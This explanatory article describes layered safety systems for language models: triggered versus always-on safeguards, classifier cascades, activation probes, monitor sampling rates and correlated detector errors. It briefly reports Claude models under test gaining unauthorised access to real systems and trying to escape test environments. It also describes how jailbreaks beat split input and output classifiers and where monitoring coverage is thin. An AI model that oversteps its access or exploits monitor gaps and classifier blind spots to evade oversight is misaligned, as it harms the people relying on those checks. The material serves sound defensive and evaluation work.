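# Always-on and triggered intervention in layered AI safety systems

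## What is the difference between an always-on and a triggered safety layer?

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually combine several safeguards, which engineers call layers, because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, give it standing instructions, use other programs to screen its traffic, and pay people to investigate suspicious accounts.

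An always-on layer, such as safety training, changes or constrains every output, whether or not anything looks wrong. A triggered layer acts only when a detector's risk score crosses a preset threshold. The detector is a program that scores a request, an output or the model's internal activity. The choice between them affects how much harm gets through and how many harmless users notice the safeguard.

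### One request, several layers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a layered safety system. Suppose a user asks gpt-5-thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers, for help altering a virus. The first layer is the model itself, which OpenAI trained to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about "dual-use" biology, which is useful to both vaccine makers and weapon makers. The second layer is the system message, a block of standing instructions that OpenAI trains its models to rank above anything a developer or user writes. The training and the system message both shape every reply.

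A fast classifier then scans the user's message, any calls to external tools and the finished reply for biological content. Anything it flags goes to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that determines which category of threat the reply falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The system withholds dangerous replies. If the request comes through the API, the interface for outside developers' programs, the system may instead cut the reply off partway. Later, automated systems and human specialists in biological threats review conversations, ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

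Training alone makes the model answer most of these prompts safely. OpenAI tested the model without the later layers, using prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and it answered safely 92.1% of the time. The later layers are meant to catch the unsafe answers in the remaining 8% or so of cases.

The classifier and monitor, which OpenAI calls "always-on", run on all of this model's traffic, but they don't change a conversation about cooking.

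### Checking and acting are separate choices

"Always-on" can describe how often a system checks for trouble (detection) or how often it acts on the output (intervention), and people often confuse the two. Each can be always-on or triggered, which gives four combinations. For example, a classifier that reads every output but blocks very few combines always-on detection with triggered intervention.

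Large commercial systems mostly check everything but intervene only when a check raises an alarm. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour, such as the model exceeding its authority, whenever GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, uses tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as "significant". OpenAI uses that computing power on every such run, but the monitor affects users only when it raises an alarm.

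Checking only part of the traffic and acting on alarms takes less compute. That part can be a sample or whatever an earlier detector flagged. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors its staff's use of its models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks through software tools. One monitor checks 25% of the actions that agents take through the most common agent software, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also checks everything flagged by a narrower monitor, which checks only the model's replies. Engineers call such a chain of detectors a cascade. *HARDE* (2026), a study of safety software for agents, also uses a cascade, with a lightweight trigger in front of a monitor that needs more compute.

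Some systems act on every reply but check only a sample. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter its users less, which changed the model's behaviour for everybody, and then estimated the effect from a random sample of real replies. The sampling did not affect what any user received. The faster version of the model, gpt-5-main, flattered free users 69% less and paying users 75% less than the older GPT-4o did.

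Safety layers that both check everything and act on everything are rarer. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) built a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around a model. One version of it scores every prompt for risk and adds text to it. If a prompt looks dangerous, this version adds guidance on that danger. Otherwise, it adds a note that the harness found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task.

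### What a triggered layer can do when it fires

Deployed systems respond to an alarm in at least eight ways, and often combine several.

- Block. A classifier that Anthropic deployed in August 2026 watches models under test for attempts to break out of the testing environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.
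- Stop mid-reply, as OpenAI may do with GPT-5 in the API.
- Fall back to another model. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user so, according to the launch text that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes.
- Steer, by changing the model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic planned this, among other methods, for about 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic and then reversed the plan, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
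- Add an instruction. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add text to Claude's system prompt, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes.
- Escalate to a stronger check, as GPT-5's topic classifier does with biology.
- Ask a person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex that they may have to review an action before a paused task continues. In the API the task simply stops.
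- Log for review. After each reply, Claude assesses the safety of its own conversation and gives it a priority score for human reviewers, a method that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, introduced.

Blocking prevents an action instead of only recording it, as logging does. Anthropic built its August classifier after Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

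A triggered layer can also turn on an always-on layer for a single account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users once its systems flag them as potentially high risk, and this stricter boundary stays in place for their later requests.

The Enmo harness uses triggered instructions. It consists of about 200 lines of Python and uses no second model. It checks the prompt against text patterns for harmful intent, ten categories of harm, jailbreaks (phrasing meant to talk a model out of its safety training) and injections (commands planted in a document the model reads). It also checks for innocent phrases such as "kill a process". The harness combines the matches into a risk score from 0 to 4. Each piece of guidance has its own trigger, and the harness adds it to the base safety prompt only when that trigger fires. If the score reaches a threshold and the model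 still answers with a procedure, the harness replaces the reply with a short refusal and a safe alternative. The base prompt is always on, and so is "spotlighting", which puts tags around any untrusted document and tells the model to treat the contents as data.

Khan and colleagues tested the harness on six models. The share of attacks that drew an unsafe reply fell clearly on the two weakest, from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B, and did not change significantly on the other four. The triggers seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Attacks that the keyword patterns caught were no less likely to draw an unsafe reply than attacks they missed, while spotlighting alone eliminated successful injections on all six models. Each model ran only once per condition, and the caught and missed attacks differed in content, so the result is only weak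 evidence against triggered guidance in general, but it does suggest that keyword patterns make a poor trigger.

The note on unflagged prompts made Claude Haiku 5.5 more likely to carry out attacks that the patterns missed, because it implied that the requests were approved. On attacks disguised to get past the patterns, the model completed 16% of the harmful tool tasks with the harness and none without it. Rewording the note to remove the implied approval brought the figure back to zero, but the models tested then refused more harmless tool tasks.

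### The basic quantities

A small set of numbers describes any triggered layer. The table applies them to 100,000 requests, with values chosen only for easy arithmetic.

| Term | Meaning | Assumed value | Result in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (b) | Share of all traffic that is harmful | 0.2% | 200 harmful, 99,800 harmless |
| Coverage | Share of traffic on which the detector is running | 100% | 100,000 checked |
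| Threshold | Score above which the detector fires | Set by the operator | Fixes the next two rows |
| Hit rate (t) | Share of harmful cases on which the detector fires | 90% | 180 caught, 20 missed |
| False alarm rate (f) | Share of harmless cases on which the detector fires | 1% | 998 false alarms |
| Effectiveness (e) | Share of harmful outputs the intervention stops once applied | 80% | 144 of the 180 stopped |

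The detector fires 1,178 times, and only 180 of those alarms, about 15%, concern real harm. Even a 1% false alarm rate produces mostly false alarms here, because the harmless group is 499 times as large as the harmful one.

Published reports may call the hit rate "recall" or "power." OpenAI reported a recall of 96.0% for GPT-5's topic classifier, and of 83.8% for the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult test set. A hit rate also depends on who or what labeled the cases as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude's self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false alarm rate. The 78% figure therefore excludes harm that both systems miss.

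The threshold is the only number in the table that an operator can change quickly. Lowering it catches more harm but also disrupts more people who are doing nothing harmful. In a 2026 post on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic calls the benign and low-risk requests it blocks out of caution the "safety margin", and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request to test a standard encryption protocol for research may fall within it.

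Checking only part of the traffic lowers the hit rate in proportion. If the detector in the table ran on a random half of the traffic, it would catch 90 harmful requests instead of 180, and the intervention would stop 72. Similarly, Anthropic thinks the gaps in its internal monitoring probably act more like a fixed cut in the hit rate than like a hole its model would exploit. Sampling matters less in long tasks because the monitor has more chances to read an action. If each action in a ten-action task has an independent 25% chance of review, the monitor will read at least one action 94% of the time. If the chance is 0.2% per action, that falls to 2%. According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

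### The first-order case for each design

An always-on layer runs without waiting for an alarm. At the same 80% effectiveness, it would stop 160 of the 200 harmful requests in the table, compared with 144 for the triggered layer. But it would also alter all 99,800 harmless requests, while the triggered layer alters 998. In general, an always-on layer stops a share *e* of the harm, and a triggered layer with full coverage stops *t* × *e*.

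The two layers are probably not equally effective, though, because a company that interferes with only about one request in 85 can use a much harsher measure than it would impose on everybody. If the triggered layer blocked requests outright and stopped everything it caught, it would stop 180 harmful requests, more than the always-on layer. With a hit rate of 90%, the triggered layer matches the always-on layer if it stops about 89% of the harmful requests it catches.

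This argument for triggers depends heavily on the hit rate, which varies a great deal with the detector. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied the same simple threshold rule to two collections of harmful exchanges. The hit rate was close to 100% on the one where they had a classifier trained for the task. It stayed below 80% on the other, a set of red-teaming conversations scored by Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. The choice of alarm rule mattered little by comparison, because the quality of the score limits how well any rule can perform.

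One of the Enmo experiments comes close to a direct test of the two designs. Khan and colleagues tried making most of their safety prompt triggered. When an incoming prompt matched none of the trigger patterns, the model received two sentences of instruction instead of the full text. On the test items they used to vet changes, unsafe replies from GPT-5.3-Codex rose from two to eight. The six additional replies came from five tool-using tasks, including a request to post a fabricated exposé of a company. The model had refused all five tasks under the full prompt, but none of them matched the patterns.

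## How do detection errors combine when layers are stacked?

A trigger often depends on more than one detector. For example, GPT-5's topic classifier and reasoning monitor must both flag a biology reply before the system withholds it. Other systems run several detectors and act as soon as any of them fires. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses some real cases, while acting on any single alarm does the reverse. A designer can estimate both effects from each detector's hit rate and false alarm rate.

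### Requiring every detector, or any one

Suppose two detectors each have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

If the system acts only when both detectors fire, it catches 90% of 90% of the harmful requests, or 81%, and wrongly acts on 1% of 1% of the harmless ones, or 0.01%. If it acts when either detector fires, it misses a harmful request only when both detectors miss it. This happens 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%, so the system catches 99% of harmful requests. But a harmless request sets off neither detector 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time, so the false alarm rate rises to 1.99%.

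The same reasoning works for any number of detectors:

- **All must fire (the AND rule).** Combined hit rate = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ. Combined false alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.
- **Any one suffices (the OR rule).** Combined miss rate = (1 − t₁) × (1 − t₂) × … × (1 − tₙ). Combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ).

The table applies these rules to the earlier example of 100,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful.

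| Rule | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| Both must fire | 162 | 10 | 94% |
| Either suffices | 198 | 1,986 | 9% |

The AND rule loses 18 catches here but removes 988 false alarms. A cascade involves the same trade-off. For GPT-5, multiplying the classifier's 96.0% recall by the monitor's 83.8% gives a combined hit rate of about 80%. The actual rate may be higher because the monitor's test set was difficult.

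Face detection is a well-known example of this arithmetic. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that passes each small window of a photograph through a chain of classifiers and discards the window if it fails at any stage. Suppose there are ten stages, and each passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows that reach it. The chain then finds 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and passes only 0.30¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the other windows. If each stage passed 95% of faces instead of 99%, the chain would find only about 60% of them. Designers therefore set low thresholds for the early stages and accept many false alarms there.

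These products are exact even when the stages' errors are not independent, because Viola and Jones measure each stage on the windows that earlier stages let through. Those windows are harder than average, so a later stage produces more false alarms at the same hit rate. Someone who tested ten classifiers separately on ordinary images and multiplied their rates would be assuming independence, and could get a very different answer.

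### What a trigger costs in protection

The *t* × *e* result for a triggered layer is another case of the AND rule, because the detector must fire and the intervention must then work. With *e* = 0.90 and *t* = 0.95, putting an always-on intervention behind a detector lowers the share of harm it stops from 0.90 to 0.855.

A loss of 4.5 percentage points raises the share of harm that gets through from 10% to 14.5%, an increase of nearly half. The detector matters more when the intervention is better. If the intervention stops 99% of harm when always on, putting it behind the same detector raises the share that gets through from 1% to almost 6%. No improvement to the intervention can bring that share below 5%, because the detector misses 5% of the harm. If two such detectors must both fire before the 90% intervention acts, it stops only about 81% of the harm.

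The usual argument for layering is that an always-on layer and a triggered layer together let through much less harm than either alone. If the always-on layer stops 90% of the harm and the triggered layer stops 85.5% of what remains, only 1.45% gets through. This calculation assumes the triggered layer works as well on requests that get past the always-on layer as it does on harmful requests in general, but those requests are probably harder for it to catch.

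### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.05%, and one request in 100,000 is harmful. Ten million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises about 5,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900, so only about one alarm in 54 is genuine.

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reasoning backwards from evidence to its cause:

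share of alarms that are genuine = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

When *b* is tiny, the false alarm rate *f* affects the figure much more than the hit rate does. Raising the hit rate to 100% would improve the figure only to one in 51, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold would bring it to about one in six.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which are affected by two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms long before the share fell that low. Nobody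 had tested this in computer security, but studies of people running power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

Current monitors for AI agents are already near that level. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors concerned safe runs. Those figures come from benchmarks, which usually contain a much higher share of harmful runs than real traffic, so the share of false alarms would probably be considerably higher in deployment.

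A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a stronger monitor reviews the 5,095 alarms in the example and confirms 95% of the genuine ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 90 genuine alarms and 50 false ones, so nearly two thirds are genuine, but the system misses five more of the requests it should catch.

### Errors accumulate over a session

The OR rule also applies over time, because each exchange a user has with a model gives the detector another chance to fire by mistake. If the false alarm rate is 0.05% per exchange and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 exchanges is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Over 1,000 exchanges, which a long agent task might involve, it is about 39%. Hits accumulate in the same way, and so does the chance that a monitor sampling a long task reviews at least one action.

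Errors within a session often aren't independent, though. A virologist who sets off a biology detector once will probably set it off again, because the subject of the conversation stays the same, while somebody planning a holiday may never set it off. The 4.9% figure then overstates how many sessions have a false alarm, and the sessions that do have one tend to have more of them than the figure implies.

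An operator can avoid the assumption by setting the threshold on whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents for runs that are heading towards a wrong answer. It takes successful runs, records the highest warning score in each, and sets a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed. A run sets off an alarm only if its highest score crosses the threshold, so this method limits false alarms per run however closely the steps are related.

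### Do separately built systems fail independently?

Engineers relied on independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million random tests. Of these versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests,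 whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this one program, and argued only that redundancy may help less than the independence calculation predicts. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing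 it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two sound programs can always outvote a bad one. Voting doesn't help when two of the three share a fault, and the worst trios still failed on 419 tests.

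Language models also share mistakes, which matters because many detectors are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and résumé ratings. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

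A detector can be wrong about a harmful request in only one way, by missing it, so the more useful number for detectors is how often two systems err on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, mostly on judging how one sentence bears on another. On the main test, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same sort could not raise that above about 2.6.

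*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. None of these tasks is safety screening, so the numbers don't transfer directly to detectors, but they make independent errors a poor default assumption.

### How correlated misses undo a second layer

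Suppose a detector screens 1,000 harmful requests, 900 plainly worded and 100 disguised. It misses 1% of the plain ones and 91% of the disguised ones, which is 9 + 91 = 100 misses, so it catches 90% overall.

Suppose another team builds a second detector with the same strengths and weaknesses, and within each group of requests its errors are independent of the first detector's. Almost no plain requests escape both detectors, but 91% of 91% of the disguised ones do, which is about 83 requests. Multiplying the two overall miss rates, 10% × 10%, would predict only 10. The second detector therefore catches 17 of the first's 100 misses instead of 90, about 81% fewer than predicted.

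This can happen even if the detectors share no code or training data, as long as the same requests are hard for all of them to detect. A third detector of the same kind would still leave about 75 of the original 100 misses. A cruder detector that catches only 70% of requests, but catches plain and disguised ones equally well, would leave 30. A second layer's hit rate on the first layer's misses therefore matters more than its overall hit rate. This is especially true against an adversary who keeps trying, because they are looking for requests that every layer misses.

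Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, then

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

When the miss rates are equal, ρ is the share of the expected gain that is lost. In the example, ρ is about 0.81. At Kohli's average of 0.39, both detectors would miss 45 of the 1,000 requests rather than the 10 predicted under independence, so the added layer would still help a good deal, but less than expected.

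Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a real stack, running automated attacks on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. When they attacked each safeguard separately, most pairs failed on much the same harmful requests, with correlations from about 0.5 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards agreed just as closely, at 0.62. Most of the overlap therefore seems to arise because some harmful requests are easy to get this model to answer, rather than because the safeguards are alike. This fits the example above, in which difficulty alone produces the correlation. Kohli's results fit it less well. Disagreement among human annotators about an item, used as a measure of difficulty, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main test, though models may find different things difficult than people do.

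One of the stack's seven safeguards, a separate guard model, provided nearly all of the protection. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3% by itself, and the full stack cut it to 2%. The other six safeguards together still let through 57%, compared with 65% for the strongest of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% for those six by counting only the requests that beat all of them in separate tests, so testing layers one at a time made the combination look more effective than it was.

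Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%, which is far more misleading. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the product counts them six times. Anyone who multiplies published figures for complete systems, instead of measuring what each layer adds, will make the same mistake.

### When correlated errors help

Under the OR rule, it is worse for detectors to miss the same harmful requests but better for them to wrongly flag the same harmless ones, because two false alarms on one request disturb one person instead of two. The opposite is true under the AND rule. When both detectors miss the same harmful request, the system misses one request instead of two, but when both wrongly flag the same harmless request, the second check fails to correct the first.

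The next table uses the earlier pair of detectors, each with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where their misses and their false alarms each have a correlation of 0.39.

| Rule | Caught, independent | Caught, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must fire | 162 | 169 | 10 | 395 |
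| Either suffices | 198 | 191 | 1,986 | 1,601 |

False alarms from a pair of layers that must both flag a request rise almost fortyfold, by far the largest change. If a topic classifier and the monitor behind it both tend to flag ordinary toxicology questions, the monitor will clear far fewer people than its separate test results suggest.

If a system raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does, its false alarm rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the rates (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, 2026). Two detectors with false alarm rates of 1% each therefore have a combined rate between 1% and 2%. The same paper used several classifiers to warn of changes in the traffic reaching a safety system. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, and the best pair detected 48. Adding a third detected no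 more changes, and with fixed thresholds, each added classifier can raise the false alarm rate but not lower it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and found that false refusals overlap. Run separately, the safeguards refused 60 of the prompts between them, fewer than the 81 expected if their refusals were independent. But when stacked, they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven are always-on layers. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Together they produced refusals that neither had produced separately, and they changed the activity that the stack's activation probes measure. The AND and OR rules combine the decisions of detectors that receive the same material, so they cannot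 predict how a stack will behave once one layer alters what the next one receives.

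## How does a cascade of classifiers work, and what has it achieved?

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of building a cascade for a commercial model. In 2025 the company ran two classifiers on all traffic. It replaced them with a single stronger classifier that needed more compute, then used a cascade to cut that compute about fortyfold.

### Two classifiers working separately

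Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution, for what the system should allow and forbid. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team used a language model to generate allowed and forbidden prompts and replies from these rules, then translated and paraphrased them to add variety.

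They then trained two classifiers on the examples. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the model's reply as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to give detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful to them.

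Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of them got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is little evidence of how well a usable system would hold up.

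One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier fired. A triggered layer depends on both the detector and the code that carries out the intervention, and Anthropic now tests the two together.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That rise, equal to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

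In a public test that February, 339 people tried to get past the classifiers. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader showed participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to see what each layer contributed. With safety training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other layers, which is a good result for a second layer, since layers often fail on the same cases.

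### Judging the reply together with the prompt

Further testing at Anthropic showed that attackers could exploit this design because each classifier saw only half of the conversation. They could write prompts whose parts looked harmless separately, or obtain replies that looked harmless without the prompt.

These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Somebody who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive unreliable answers. The drop in score varied a lot between the two attacks, though, so other attacks may exist that reduce capability less.

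*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates a model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the prompt first, then scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt as the model writes. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well when the team gave it the reply.

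The change made the system harder to break. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the new one. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run because it used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read every reply, while the old output classifier used a small model.

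### Why escalating allows a weak first stage

Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The smaller one uses about a third as much compute and screens all traffic. It flags about 10% of that traffic, and only the flagged exchanges go to the large classifier, which decides whether to refuse.

A classifier that flags 10% of traffic can work well as a first stage, because a false alarm uses some computing power but the user usually never learns of it. The same classifier would be unusable if it refused everything it flagged. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.036% for this cascade, so about one in 280 flagged exchanges ended in a refusal.

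This tolerance for false alarms matters because a weak detector can often catch most of the harm if its threshold is low enough. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes low-compute detectors for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best of these detectors caught 43% of such conversations, and the best language model tested caught 55%. Neither is good enough to use alone. At false alarm rates of 20% to 40%, the low-compute detector caught far more, but a second stage would then have to run on at least a fifth of the traffic.

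An attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one, so Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. How well this works on new kinds of attack depends on whether the low threshold leaves enough margin.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking one exchange is

cost = c₁ + q × c₂

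where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages and *q* is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. Harmful requests are so rare that *q* is almost the same as the first stage's false alarm rate.

If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per input, the small one uses about 0.33. With 10% of inputs escalated, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per input, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything.

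The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, so even a second stage that used no compute would save less than a quarter of the remaining total. To reduce compute much further, Anthropic needed a more efficient way to screen everything.

### A probe that reads the model's own activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. It adds very little computation because the protected model already computes the activations. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

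The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score at token t = w · aₜ + c

Here aₜ is the list of activations at that token from all the model's layers, *w* is the list of weights and *c* is a constant. A positive score means the exchange is more likely harmful than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter open model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

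A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake, and a single high score may stop a long, harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce these errors by averaging the scores of 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that only a run of high-scoring tokens counts. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

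Training the probe is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must produce a score at every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would learn to give it a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless.

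Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the training error by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

weight of token t = exp(sₜ ÷ τ) ÷ (sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over all tokens)

In this formula, *s* is the smoothed score, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. With three tokens scoring −4, 0 and 4, the last receives about 98% of the weight and the first only 0.03%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty in training, provided that it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly, which suits a system where one alarm can end a reply.

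The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the large one. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or reading fewer of the model's layers made it worse. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which matters more if the probe acts alone than if it only escalates exchanges for further checking.

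### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the system runs a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system stops a reply when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the reply continues. If the classifier instead gives −1, the final score is 0.65 and the reply stops, even though the classifier alone would have let it through. Once an exchange reaches the second stage, a negative score from one detector does not necessarily prevent a stop, whereas it would in a system that requires both to fire.

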